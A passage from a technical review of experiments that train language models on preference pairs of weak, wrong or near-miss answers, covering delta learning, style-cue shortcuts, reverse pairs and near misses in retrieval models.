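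Overlap between the teachers' errors and the student's is harmless if both teachers share the student's errors equally. It is harmful if it grows with accuracy, because the better teacher will then tend to share more of the student's errors than the weaker one. Using two teachers from one family might help, since more of their errors should cancel, but both could then resemble a student from that family. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, raise the same concern about habits such as formatting, which can differ between two fixed teachers in a way that no amount of data averages out.

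Shared errors can also help. If the weaker teacher in the example leaned 0.3 further toward the student's error than the better one did, the interference would become −0.144 and add to the signal, for a total of 0.18, five times the signal alone. This corresponds to rejecting answers that contain the student's own mistakes, as a well-chosen near miss does. To arrange this deliberately, a developer has to know which of the student's beliefs are wrong, and perhaps nobody knows that on a frontier task.

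## Experiments that train on pairs of flawed answers

In theory, a model can improve by training on two answers that are both wrong, or both worse than its own. Several groups have tried this with language models, and most of the models improved. The reason is less clear, because in one experiment training still helped when the researchers deliberately preferred wrong answers to right ones.

### Ranking answers by how wrong they are

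Yao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Varying Shades of Wrong*, trained a model on wrong answers alone. They used four tasks in which some wrong answers are measurably better than others:

- filling three blanks in a factual puzzle, scored by the share of blanks the model gets right
- finding the shortest path through a network, scored by how close the path comes to the best possible length
- writing a biography, scored by the share of its claims that Wikipedia supports
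- answering multiple-choice commonsense questions, scored by a program that rates how plausible each option is

If the shortest path has length 5 and the longest has length 17, a path of length 8 scores 0.75 and one of length 11 scores 0.5. Both are wrong, but a ranking should put the path of length 8 first.

The researchers collected answers from Llama3-8B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, threw away the correct ones, and had language models rank the rest without seeing the scores. In one method, the ranking model compared two answers directly, and its choice counted only if it stayed the same when the researchers swapped the order of the answers. In another, the model graded each answer from 0 to 5, and the researchers kept only the pairs with the widest gaps between grades.

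Averaged over all the methods, the rankings agreed with the scores only 55.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Preferring the longer answer did slightly worse than guessing. The best method, at 70.9%, used GPT-4o's grades and kept only the 10% of pairs whose grades differed most. With this method, GPT-4o correctly ranked 79.5% of pairs of Llama3-8B's biographies, but only 58.6% of pairs of its own.

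Yao and colleagues then trained Llama3-8B with DPO on sets of 4,000 pairs. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the training pairs came from all three models.

| Task | Before training | Wrong pairs, ranked by GPT-4o's grades | Wrong pairs, ranked by the true scores | Right over wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual puzzles | 55.5 | 56.5 | 58.1 | 78.7 |
| Commonsense | 66.9 | 67.7 | 69.7 | 71.1 |
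| Shortest path | 14.2 | 30.3 | 22.6 | 26.8 |
| Biographies | 2.7 | 12.9 | 8.6 | not tested |

The shortest-path result is impressive because the model saw no correct path in training, yet it found the correct path about twice as often afterwards. Some of the wrong answers came from GPT-4o and may have been better than anything Llama3-8B would write, but accuracy still rose to 29.2% when all the answers came from Llama3-8B. A plausible explanation is that the skill needed to shorten a path from 11 to 8 also helps to shorten it from 8 to 5.

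The results for the factual puzzles are more disappointing. Even perfectly ranked pairs of wrong answers raised accuracy by less than three points, while right-over-wrong pairs raised it by 23. The model could clearly learn something that carried over to new puzzles, but the wrong answers taught very little of it. Each blank is worth one point, so ranking two wrong answers should reveal which blanks count, as with the sorting program. Perhaps the wrong answers taught so little because the three entries have to fit together, and no wrong answer contains a set that does.

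More accurate rankings did not reliably lead to more correct answers either; the correlation between the two was 0.002. On shortest paths, GPT-4o's grades worked better than the true scores. Its grades may have reflected sound reasoning that a score based only on path length does not measure, or the pairs with the widest gaps may have been more useful. The difference could also be chance, since the test sets held only about a tenth of each task's 380 to 625 questions.

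The shortest-path training also partly carried over to finding the maximum flow, a different kind of network problem. With GPT-4o's rankings, the model's mistakes became much smaller, and the average score of its wrong answers rose from 0.11 to between 0.33 and 0.35. Mistakes remained about as common, as the share of correct answers went from 6.9% to between 6.6% and 10.9%.

Yao and colleagues needed answer keys to find and remove the correct answers, and they acknowledge that their experiments don't fully reflect tasks where nobody has a key.

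### Three headings over two

Geng and colleagues first tested their delta learning hypothesis on something easy to count, the number of bold section headings in an answer. When asked to include bold sections, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote 5.9 on average. They then had the same model write answers with an exact number of headings and used those as training data.

| Training | Headings in chosen answer | Headings in rejected answer | Average headings afterwards |
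|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 5.9 |
| SFT | 9 | – | 24.6 |
| SFT | 3 | – | 4.4 |
| SFT | 2 | – | 2.9 |
| DPO | 3 | 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO | 2 | 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO | 3 | 3 | 6.1 |

SFT on answers with three headings brought the average number of headings down towards three. DPO on pairs where the answer with three headings was preferred to one with two raised the average to 81.1, although no training answer had more than three. Reversing the labels almost eliminated headings, and pairing answers with equal numbers of headings changed almost nothing. The controls make this clean evidence that training on a pair can move a model beyond both answers, in the direction of the difference between them.

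After training, the model put nearly every word in bold, including words like "the" and "of", and one answer about graph theory went from 5 headings to 89. Geng and colleagues had defined quality as the number of headings, so this was an enormous improvement by their measure, though any reader would call the answer broken. The increase in headings is not evidence that the model learned when headings help.

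The pairs showed which way to change an answer but not when to stop. Preferring three headings to two is consistent with "more is always better", with "three is ideal" and with "use enough headings to divide up the text". The data didn't rule out the first interpretation. A pair in which six headings were preferred to sixty would have done so, much as a wrong example narrows the upper description in Young, Plotkin and Linz's program.

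The original model averaged 5.9 headings, but it could presumably have written 89 if asked. The experiment therefore can't show that training on weak pairs extends what a model can do.

### Small models as teachers

Geng and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 50,000 general prompts to prefer its own answers over those of a 3B model from the same family. The chosen answers were all the model's own, so none was better than what it could already write. Its average on eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.3, with gains on seven of them. Training with the labels reversed instead lowered the average to 63.2, and SFT on the model's own answers lowered it to 62.7. The differences are small but in the predicted directions.

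The main experiment had a much larger effect. It started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open model that had gone through SFT but not preference training. The usual next step is DPO on the Tülu 3 preference data, in which many answers come from models with 70 billion parameters or more and GPT-4o picks the best, at a cost of about $10,000. Geng and colleagues used answers from only two small models in the same family and always preferred the larger model's answer, so they needed no judge. The table gives averages over eleven benchmarks.

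| Preference data | Model that wrote the chosen answers | Tülu-3-8B after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Tülu 3 preference data | several, mostly much stronger | 63.0 |

The lead of 63.4 over 63.0 means little, since the higher figure is the best of five runs with different random seeds, a practice that Tülu 3's developers also followed. But matching the expensive data is striking. AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model judges the answers, contributed about a third of the total gain, but both datasets still produced gains of a little over four points without it.

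The 3B teacher was, however, much better than the student at MATH, scoring 63.1 to the student's 31.2, so the student's rise to 42.6 on that test may owe a lot to seeing better solutions. GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, is a fairer test of the hypothesis because the two models started out nearly equal, with Llama 3.2 3B at 75.7 and the student at 76.0. Training raised the student's score to 81.5, whereas SFT on the same 3B answers lowered it to 70.3, according to slides by Geng and Lambert (2026), in *Research in the Wild*. The result from the smallest Qwen pair is more impressive, because the student rose from 76.0 to 79.8 on GSM8K even though the model that wrote the chosen answers scored only 66.2.

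A student that outperforms both its teachers has not necessarily learned from pairs of wrong answers. A teacher that scores 66.2% still gets most problems right, so many of these pairs must contain one correct and one wrong solution, and the student could have learned from those alone.

Most of the pairs are not near misses either. One that comes close is about a problem on handing out 30 cupcakes to a class. Both answers calculate that 24 students are present, but the rejected one leaves out the two adults and ends with 6 cupcakes left instead of 4. In a more typical pair, the question is when humans first settled. The chosen answer is a structured account of migrations out of Africa, while the rejected one is short, confused and brings in the formation of the solar system. Geng and colleagues note that the two answers in a pair often differ greatly in content. Bundy would call these far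 misses, because many differences could explain why one answer was chosen and the other rejected. With up to 265,000 pairs, differences unrelated to quality may largely average out.

### Gaps that are too small or point the wrong way

To find out how much the quality delta matters, Geng and colleagues took seven Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and made a dataset from each of the 21 possible pairings. GPT-4o rated a sample of each model's answers from 1 to 5. The student's average score rose with the gap between the two models' ratings up to about 0.55 and then levelled off. Improving the chosen answers also stopped helping much once they came from a model about as good as the student. The 3B model's answers could match the Tülu 3 data because both datasets had rating gaps beyond the point where gains level off.

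Two pairings, 72B over 32B and 72B over 14B, made the student worse than it was before training. Training on these pairs made both the chosen and the rejected answers less likely. Geng and colleagues suspect that this is especially harmful when both answers are much better than the student's own, because training then pushes the student away from good answers.

These results don't count against near misses, because none of the 21 datasets tested them. The pairs that did worst had small gaps in quality, but their texts could still differ greatly. The 72B and 32B models write separate answers, which may share only the question and a similar rating. In a near miss, the texts almost match but the gap in quality can be large, because one wrong digit can make a correct solution useless.

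The labels didn't have to be very accurate. GPT-4o rated the 3B model's answer above the 1.5B model's in 80.5% of their pairs. Training on GPT-4o's labels gave an average of 62.9, slightly below the 63.4 from always preferring the larger model's answer.

The model that supplies the chosen answers can also be better on average but worse at something important. Before preference training, the student scored 90.1 on tests of resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into unsafe answers. After training on pairs in which Qwen 3B's answer was chosen over Qwen 1.5B's, it scored 74.7. Geng and colleagues point out that the 3B model is itself easier to jailbreak than the 1.5B model (57.6 against 71.1), so on this measure the chosen answers came from the worse model.

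That can't be the whole explanation, because Llama 3.2 3B resists jailbreaks better than the 1B model, and training on that pair still lowered the student's score to 82.0. The Tülu 3 data lowered it to 79.1. Geng and colleagues think the prompts that all these datasets share may be partly to blame, because the student can't learn from a difference in safety that the prompts never bring out.

### Preferring wrong answers to right ones

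Lee and colleagues tested the idea on models that write out long chains of reasoning, with Nemotron-8B as the student. For one set of pairs, they labelled answers from s1-7B as better than those from the smaller s1-3B, without checking whether any were right. In maths, DPO on these pairs helped about as much as DPO on pairs of right and wrong answers from the far stronger DeepSeek-R1. The source of the answers mattered much more with SFT, which made the student worse when it used s1-7B's answers and better when it used DeepSeek-R1's.

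They then tested how much the correctness of the final answer mattered. Using 3,500 maths problems and solutions from a single model, Nemotron-4B, they built four sets of pairs: right over wrong, right over right, wrong over wrong, and wrong over right. The student averaged about 71.1% on maths benchmarks before training and between 71.9% and 73.0% after training on any of the four sets, including wrong over right. Right over wrong gave the highest score and wrong over wrong the lowest.

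Lee and colleagues conclude that much of the useful signal lies in the quality of the reasoning, not in whether the answer is right. Their result seems to count against this. Wrong solutions should contain worse reasoning on average than right ones by the same model, so if the student were learning from reasoning quality, training it to prefer wrong solutions to right ones should have made it worse. Lee and colleagues rated the reasoning in other datasets but don't report ratings for these four.

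The student's gain from right-over-right pairs is also puzzling. If the choice between two correct solutions is arbitrary, each is equally likely to be the chosen one, so DPO's updates should cancel on average. They did cancel when Geng and colleagues paired answers that each had three headings. The gain therefore suggests that something other than the ranking helped the student.

One possible explanation for the improvement is how the researchers picked the final model. They kept the best-performing version saved before training converged, and the best of several noisy scores tends to look like an improvement even if training did nothing. They don't report how much the scores vary between runs. Another possibility is that training on almost any pairs of this kind makes the student's answers a little more regular.

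Reversed labels made Geng and colleagues' models worse, both with headings and with the 3B sibling's answers. These results may be compatible with Lee and colleagues'. In the reversed pairs from two models, the chosen answers consistently came from the weaker one, so training steadily pushed the student toward worse answers. In Lee and colleagues' pairs, one model wrote both solutions, and a wrong one might be sound until a slip near the end. Training also used at most 8,192 tokens of context, so late errors in very long solutions may never have reached the student. Labels based on final answers would then be a poor measure of the text the student trained on.

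Whatever the cause, a student can improve even when the labels are backwards, so improvement after training on wrong-over-wrong pairs doesn't by itself show that the student learned what makes one wrong answer better than another. Showing that requires a comparison with reversed or random labels.

The differences among the four sets made slightly more sense on science and engineering questions, which the student had not trained on. Both sets with wrong rejected answers (57.3% and 57.1%) beat both sets with right ones (56.7% and 56.6%). One would expect this if the student had learned to avoid faulty reasoning, but the scores span only about 0.6 points.

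Lee and colleagues provide more direct evidence about reasoning. They had a language model rate each solution on five qualities, then trained a student model on only the pairs with the largest gap in one quality. With 5,000 pairs, the student did about as well as with all 16,500. Choosing pairs by "step coherence", whether each step follows from the one before, worked most consistently. A gap in step coherence is fairly close to the isolated faulty step of a near miss. But 87% of the 1,000 pairs with the largest gaps in step coherence were also among the top 1,000 for gaps in having a sensible overall strategy, so it is hard to separate the effects of the two qualities. The experiment also didn't include a comparison with 5,000 pairs picked at random.

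### Combining several weak signals

If one pair of weak teachers improves a student in some ways but also teaches it some unwanted behaviors, combining several pairs might work better. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models*, trained a separate adapter for each pair of models and merged the adapters into one. All the teachers scored below the student, Qwen3-8B, on the tests they had in common.

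| | Reasoning | Answering questions by searching |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 72.5 | 50.7 |
| Best single pair of teachers | 77.2 | 53.7 |
| One training run on all pairs mixed together | 74.9 | 52.8 |
| Separate adapters, averaged | 76.5 | 56.9 |
| Separate adapters, aligned and then averaged | 79.3 | 58.0 |

Sun and colleagues combined three pairs of teachers for the reasoning results and four for the search results. Pooling the data was worse than using the best pair alone. Separate adapters did better, especially when the researchers first rotated each adapter's internal directions to line up with those of a reference adapter. For search, they replaced DPO with ORPO, which includes an SFT term, because DPO had lowered the share of correctly formatted answers from 97% to 83%.

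Merging may help because training on each pair strengthened one good search habit and weakened another. Before training, the student checked information in 57.2% of its attempts and adapted its searches in 23.6%. Training on Search-R1 7B over 3B raised adaptive searching to 88.9% but cut checking to 5.3%. Training on Qwen3 4B over 1.7B raised checking to 75.9% but cut adaptive searching to 14.7%. The merged model did both more often than the original student, checking in 61.2% of attempts and adapting in 56.7%. This fits the logistic regression theorem, in which unrelated errors do less harm when they aren't all in the same direction.

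Only 17.6% to 23.6% of these pairs contain one answer that exactly matches the correct answer and one that doesn't, so it is hard to say how many pairs were labeled correctly overall. Among the pairs that could be checked, the larger model picked the correct answer in 84.5% to 89.1% of search pairs but only about two thirds of reasoning pairs. The student still improved, even though it was trained to prefer the wrong answer in about a third of the reasoning pairs that could be checked.

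Sun and colleagues write that both answers are wrong in most pairs. That is plausible for search but unlikely for reasoning, where the pairs come from GSM8K and they report that the teachers solve between 62% and 84% of the test problems. If the teachers do about as well on the training problems, both answers are right in more than half of the reasoning pairs. In that case, the student may be learning from differences in how two correct solutions are written, and the gains are weak evidence about learning from two wrong ones.

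One family of teachers, ZeroSearch, made the student worse. ZeroSearch trains search agents with a language model standing in for the search engine. Training the student to prefer the 7B agent's answers to the 3B agent's lowered its score by 1.3 points on MuSiQue, a set of questions that take several searches to answer. Sun and colleagues suggest that the stand-in search engines presented the two agents with different levels of difficulty, so the agents learned different things rather than the same thing to different degrees. Another family, trained by self-play, failed in a similar way. A larger model from the same family is usually a better teacher, but given these exceptions, developers need to test each pair on the student before relying on it.

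They also repeated their training with three random seeds, which few of the other experiments did. The reasoning average varied by 0.9 points with their own merging method and by 1.7 with a rival one, and scores on MuSiQue alone varied by about three points. The 1.1-point range across four kinds of pair in Lee and colleagues' experiment is no larger than some of this variation between seeds, though that experiment used a different student model and different tests.

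### Olmo 3's preference data

The developers of the open model Olmo 3 built delta learning into its training. According to Geng and Lambert, they combined two kinds of pair. For the first, they had several models answer each prompt, deliberately including weak ones, then had a judge rate the answers and used the worst as the rejected answer. For the second, they skipped the judge and labelled a large model's answer as preferred to a small one's, such as Qwen3 32B's to Qwen3 0.6B's. The developers of another open model, SmolLM3, arrived at a similar set-up.

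This is only half of what the delta learning experiments tested. Olmo 3's developers kept strong chosen answers and widened the gap by making the rejected ones worse, so most of the pairs probably don't contain two poor answers. The pairs are also about as far from near misses as they can be. The developers had a strong model to write the chosen answers, so they had little reason to use a weaker one.

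Geng and Lambert also list problems they had not expected from reading the research papers. Some models introduced themselves as ChatGPT, DeepSeek or Qwen, presumably because they had learned the names from the other models' answers. Some did better on tests of hallucination but seemed to hallucinate more in use. And the best model after SFT was not always the best one to train with DPO. In one case, a model that scored lower than another after SFT scored much higher after both had been through DPO, so the value of a set of pairs depends heavily on the model that trains on them.

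## How pairs teach style cues and blanket rejection

The models that began to call themselves ChatGPT after preference training had learned something from their pairs that their developers didn't want. A model can order every pair correctly and still miss the concept. It may have learned to rely on a spurious feature that predicts the label, such as length or formatting. Or it may have learned that an answer is bad for every prompt, when the answer only failed to fit one.

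### When two models write every answer

In the two-model recipe for delta learning, the larger model writes every chosen answer, so any habit more common in one of the two models helps predict which answer is chosen, regardless of the answers' quality.

Curci and colleagues worked out how much it helps. Suppose the larger model uses bullet points in 90% of its answers and the smaller one in 20%, and the two write independently. Only the chosen answer has bullet points in 72% of pairs (0.9 × 0.8), and only the rejected answer has them in 2%. In the other 26%, both answers have them or neither does, so a guess is right half the time. Someone who looks at nothing but bullet points will pick the chosen answer in 72% + 13% = 85% of pairs. For a feature with rates $p_c$ in chosen answers and $p_r$ in rejected ones, the accuracy is

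$$\text{Acc} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|.$$

Collecting more pairs doesn't help, because it doesn't change how often each model uses bullet points. A student can also exploit bullet points when the two models use them equally often on average. Suppose one model uses them in 90% of its answers to maths prompts and 20% of its answers in general chat, and the other model does the reverse. With equal numbers of each prompt type, both models average 55% and the formula gives an accuracy of 50%, but a student that can tell maths from chat can still reach 85%.

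If many models write the answers, a model that often uses bullet points will sometimes supply the chosen answer and sometimes the rejected one, so the difference between how often chosen and rejected answers use bullet points should shrink. It won't disappear if better models use more bullet points.

A cue this strong could also keep the student from learning more useful differences between the responses. DPO gives less weight to a pair once the student orders it correctly, so a student that orders most pairs correctly from formatting learns less from their other differences.

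### What the two-model data cost

To test this, Curci and colleagues took the prompts from a preference dataset made for the small open model OLMo 2 1B. The original answers came from many models, and a language model judged them. The researchers replaced these answers with pairs from Qwen3 4B and Qwen3 0.6B, always labeling the 4B model's answer as preferred, and trained six students on each version. The table shows each student's average on seven benchmarks and how many points it gained or lost.

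| Student | Before training | Many models and a judge | Qwen3 4B over 0.6B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | 40.2 | +3.2 | +0.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 45.4 | +3.8 | +1.6 |
| Qwen1.5 4B | 36.0 | +2.6 | −1.0 |
| Qwen1.5 7B | 44.5 | +1.1 | −3.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 43.9 | +0.5 | −0.7 |
| Aya 23 8B | 37.5 | +1.8 | +0.8 |

They tried four more pairs of models on four of the students. Averaged over all five pairs, the students gained between 0.1 and 0.8 points. The original data did better on average for every student, although two of the five pairs matched or beat it for Mistral.

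This is much less encouraging than Geng and colleagues' result, in which pairs from two small Qwen models worked as well as the expensive Tülu 3 data. The two studies used different prompts, students and pairs, so it's hard to say which result is more typical. Tuning may also matter a lot. Curci and colleagues had to lower the learning rate for the two-model data because higher rates badly damaged the students.

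It is less certain that style caused the losses. During training, students ordered the two-model pairs correctly much more often than the original pairs (a difference of about 27%) but improved less. Curci and colleagues take this as a sign that the students were exploiting cues. But the two-model pairs could also be easier to order because their responses differ more in quality, since Qwen3 0.6B is a much weaker model than Qwen3 4B.

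The evidence that the pairs contain style cues is stronger. The chosen answer was the longer one in 82% of the Qwen3 4B pairs and 87% of the Gemma pairs, compared with 55% of the original pairs. The OLMo pairs didn't show this pattern, so the researchers tested one of them for other cues. They gave a simple classifier eleven formatting features of answers to school maths problems, such as bold text and numbered lists, but not length. It scored 83% for the OLMo pair and 100% for another pair, where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect separation. The researchers didn't remove these features and train again, so the evidence linking them to the benchmark losses is still indirect.

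Adding more models repaired some of the damage. Curci and colleagues sorted nine models into three tiers by benchmark scores and always marked the higher-tier answer as preferred, without using a judge. The average gain rose from 0.55 to 1.45 points for Qwen2 1.5B, from 0.82 to 2.00 for Gemma and from 0.15 to 0.54 for Qwen1.5 4B. It fell from 0.14 to 0.06 for Mistral.

Most of the improvement came from one benchmark, IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions. On the other six, two students did about 0.4 points better than with single pairs and two did worse. IFEval was also one of the three benchmarks used to sort the models into tiers, so the students may have benefited from a better ranking of the models as well as from variety. Only the three middle-tier models wrote both chosen and rejected answers, so the top tier's habits still appeared only in chosen answers.

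### Why small edits leave fewer cues

The formula applies when two models write their answers independently. But when a near miss is made by editing the correct answer, the two answers share everything the editor leaves alone. If the original author uses bullet points 90% of the time, then both answers have them in 90% of pairs and neither has them in the rest. Every pair is a tie, so judging by bullet points gives 50% accuracy. The two solutions to 3(x − 2) = 12 have the same layout and tone and nearly the same length, so only the numbers can show which one is correct.

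If a language model does all the editing and its version is always the rejected one, the phrases it uses most will distinguish the rejected answers from the preferred ones. One way to prevent this is to put both answers through the same process.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, did this to measure biases in reward models, which often stand in for human judges. They studied length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each feature, a language model rewrote an answer to strengthen the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. Both versions were therefore rewrites and differed mainly in that feature. People judged 100 such pairs per feature, and four reward models disagreed with the majority human judgment 39.4% of the time on average. For jargon and vagueness, the models disagreed more than half the time.

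Some of these biases probably came from the training data. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, when only one answer used a list, that answer was chosen 65.5% of the time.

To correct the models, Bharadwaj and colleagues took pairs in which neither answer had the feature and used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected answer. Training on these pairs lowered average disagreement to 32.5% without hurting the models' scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models. Disagreement fell by 22.8 points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length.

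But it rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for list formatting and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. Before the correction, the models had favored lists about as much as people did and flattery slightly less. In the new pairs, both features appeared only in rejected answers, so the models learned to penalize them too heavily.

### Rejecting an answer everywhere

The near miss that ends in x = 14/3 is a correct solution to a different equation, 3x − 2 = 12. A preference pair marks it as worse only as an answer to 3(x − 2) = 12. But a language model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so if the solution appears only as a rejected answer, training may also make it less likely when the equation is 3x − 2 = 12.

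In *Bidirectional Preference Synthesis*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) looked for this problem in instruction following. If a prompt asks for exactly two bullet points and the model writes a good answer with three, the answer fails that prompt but would suit a prompt that asked for three.

The researchers started with 2,000 prompts and sampled three answers to each from Qwen3-4B-Instruct. When an answer met only some of the requirements, a stronger model gave a hint and Qwen corrected its answer. This produced 1,443 ordinary pairs, with the corrected answer chosen over the failed one.

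For some failures, the stronger model also wrote a new prompt that the failed answer would satisfy. The same two answers then formed a reverse pair with the opposite label. A separate check accepted 282 of 316 candidates. In a blind audit of 200 held-out prompts made this way, people agreed with the reversed preference 99% of the time.

Wang and colleagues trained one model with DPO on the ordinary pairs and another on both kinds. On 146 held-out cases, they measured how much training had changed each answer's per-token probability relative to the frozen copy. Both models almost always favoured the corrected answer under the original prompt. Under the new prompt, the model trained only on ordinary pairs moved in the right direction in 6.8% of cases, and the model trained on both kinds did so in 62.3%.

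A score of 6.8% is far worse than chance, so ordinary DPO had pushed down the failed answers even for prompts they satisfied. The test measures change from the frozen copy, not which answer the model would write, so the model could still get those prompts right. The reverse pairs mostly cancelled the unwanted push but created little preference, as the average margin under the new prompts went from −0.349 to 0.011.

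Several controls suggest that the new prompts have to fit the answers. Adding 282 copies of ordinary pairs left accuracy at 6.8%. Adding reverse pairs with prompts made by mechanically changing the violated requirements raised it only to 32.9%. The main result held across three training runs, which averaged 8.0% and 65.5%, and on test prompts written by a different model, Kimi K2.6.

The rejection was most indiscriminate for format. Ordinary DPO got 2.2% of the new prompts right when the original failure was in format or structure, compared with 60% when the original answer had addressed a different question, though only ten cases were of the second kind.

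The effect on actual answers was smaller, but it grew over a conversation. The next table gives scores on Multi-IF, which tests instruction following over three turns in eight languages.

| Training | First turn | Second turn | Third turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.7 | 78.1 | 69.5 |
| Ordinary pairs | 87.2 | 75.8 | 66.1 |
| With reverse pairs, prompts shuffled | 87.6 | 77.4 | 68.3 |
| With reverse pairs, requirements changed mechanically | 86.9 | 77.9 | 69.3 |
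| With reverse pairs, fitted prompts | 87.9 | 79.2 | 70.5 |

Ordinary pairs helped on the first turn but hurt on the later ones, while fitted reverse pairs helped on all three turns. Shuffled prompts, which were unrelated to the answers, still recovered about half of the difference on the later turns, so part of the benefit may come from not always rejecting the same kind of answer.

The model trained on ordinary pairs also wrote longer answers on another instruction-following test, averaging 5,920 tokens, up from 1,584 before training. With reverse pairs, the average was 2,565. Perhaps longer answers were more likely to cover every requirement, in which case the model also learned a length cue from the ordinary pairs.

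The benchmark gains may be smaller than the main run suggests. In that run, the model trained with reverse pairs scored 2.9 points higher on IFEval than the one trained without them, but over three runs the lead averaged only 1.0 point.

The method also leaves out the errors that matter most in maths and science. Wang and colleagues excluded factual, mathematical and logical errors from the reverse pairs, because no honest prompt makes a false statement the right answer. The solution to 3x − 2 = 12 is right under a different prompt only because it doesn't begin by restating the original equation, 3(x − 2) = 12. If it did, the next line would be a mistake under any prompt, and a model would be correct to reject an answer with that kind of error everywhere.

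Some errors outside formatting would be correct answers to a different prompt. Wang and colleagues rebuilt their data for function calls, in which a model fills in the arguments of a command. If a model books a flight for the wrong date, for example, the same call would be correct for a user who asked for that date. On prompts for which the model's earlier mistakes would be correct, training on reverse pairs raised the share of exactly correct calls from 72.1% to 76.8%.

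### Near misses in search

Search models offer another test for blanket rejection. Many of them turn each text into a single list of numbers, called an embedding, and treat texts with similar embeddings as similar in meaning. They tend to confuse sentences such as "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog".

Ralev, Baral and colleagues (2026), in *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization*, added near misses of this kind to the training data of four search models. These made up about 19% of the data and changed word order, negation or spatial relations. The models became better at telling negated and spatially altered sentences from the originals, but the gains for word order were less clear. Their scores on a set of general search tests fell by 8% to 9% for three models and by 40% for the fourth.

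Ralev and colleagues attribute the problem to using a single embedding, which they argue cannot represent both the topic of a sentence and its exact structure. They suggest leaving the fine distinctions to a separate checker that compares the texts token by token. A small checker of this kind separated near misses well.

Another possible explanation is that the models learned from the training data that any edit changes a sentence's meaning. Each near miss came with the original sentence as the reference and an identical copy as the correct match, so this part of the data had no small edits that kept the meaning. The experiment can't separate this explanation from the geometric one because it had no version with slightly reworded correct matches.

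*Recipe-Matching, Not Equivalence* (Habibullah, Alshiekh and colleagues, 2026) varied both the correct examples and the near misses for models that had to find another statement of the same maths problem. The correct examples were small algebraic edits (such as renamed variables), translations into another language and back, or free restatements by a language model. The study combined each kind with no near misses, near misses from an algebra program that proved each one different from the original, or near misses from a language model.

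The table shows how often the right text ranked first. The near-miss test mixes a correct edit with near misses and thousands of other problems. The reprints are competition problems printed twice in the same language, either reworded or nearly identical.

| Correct examples | Near misses | Near-miss test | Reworded reprints | Near-identical reprints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | – | 10.8% | 62.4% | 100% |
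| Algebraic edits | None | 45.3% | 58.1% | 100% |
| Algebraic edits | Algebra program | 97.4% | 51.3% | 99.4% |
| Algebraic edits | Language model | 85.9% | 34.4% | 91.8% |
| Translations | None | 18.3% | 63.5% | 100% |
| Translations | Algebra program | 74.8% | 57.9% | 100% |
| Translations | Language model | 42.2% | 46.9% | 98.2% |
| Restatements | None | 42.3% | 61.1% | 100% |
| Restatements | Algebra program | 53.5% | 39.2% | 63.5% |
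| Restatements | Language model | 38.1% | 47.7% | 90.2% |

After training on free restatements and algebraic near misses, the model found only 63.5% of the near-identical reprints, all of which the untrained model had found. In its training data, correct matches looked quite different from the original while wrong ones looked almost the same, so it may have learned to treat close resemblance as evidence against a match.

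The same near misses did no such damage alongside translations, which stay much closer to the original wording. They raised the score on the near-miss test from 18.3% to 74.8%, and the model still found every near-identical reprint. Its score on reworded reprints fell slightly, but that test has only 125 problems, too few to reliably detect differences of less than about 12 points.

Closeness doesn't fully explain the results, since near misses from a language model hurt the search for reworded reprints even alongside algebraic edits. One possible reason is that a program wrote all the correct examples and a language model wrote all the wrong ones, so authorship could again have served as a cue. A language model's near misses hurt the search for restatements, which a language model also wrote, less than the program's near misses did. These comparisons rest on a few noisy results, and some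 sets contained more near misses than others.

The algebra program made both the training near misses and the near-miss test, so models trained on those near misses had practised on the same kinds of edit. Training on algebraic edits alone also made the model worse at finding matches between problems printed in two different languages. The untrained model found 84.7% of the matches, compared with 52.1% after this training and 93.8% after training on restatements alone.

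A benchmark can fail to show any of this. Habibullah and colleagues studied one whose hardest questions set a heavily reworded correct match against barely altered wrong ones. On those questions, training on restatements with algebraic near misses gave a score of 10.3%, while training on translations with the same near misses gave 1.1%. On the near-miss test, the translations gave the higher score.

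### What a balanced set needs

Winston's four scenes already had the right mix of examples, because the arch with a wedge on top showed a change that doesn't matter. A model trained with only the near misses could conclude that every change matters.

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, tested a similar mix on reward models. A language model rewrote answers to make them better or worse in one respect, such as factual accuracy. The researchers then added pairs labelled as ties. If Δ is the difference between the two scores, the loss for a tie is

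$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log \sigma(\Delta) + \log \sigma(-\Delta)\big].$$

The loss on a tied pair is lowest, at 0.693, when the two answers have equal scores, and rises to 1.127 if either answer leads by 2. Training on ties therefore teaches the model to ignore whatever differs between the answers.

In one version, the tied answers had the same content in different styles. In another, the researchers attached two answers to an unrelated question, so both were equally useless. Every version with ties did better than training on the quality pairs alone. Ties with matching content worked best on a test of harmless rewording, and ties with unrelated questions worked best on RewardBench.

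These experiments suggest that a balanced set needs both near misses and correct examples that make equally small changes to the original answer. For the equation, the near miss changes 6 to 2, and a matching correct example might add the step 3x = 12 + 6 before 3x = 18. The same process should produce both, so that differences in style don't reveal the label. If a rejected answer would suit another prompt, the set should include that prompt too. It also still needs ordinary, varied correct examples.

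DPO has no label for a tie, but a developer can include a tied pair twice, once in each order. Adding the two losses gives twice the tie loss above, with Δ replaced by DPO's scaled margin. None of these experiments tried the full combination on a model that writes long solutions. The combination would take more expertise than collecting near misses alone, because someone has to know which small changes are harmless as well as which are mistakes.

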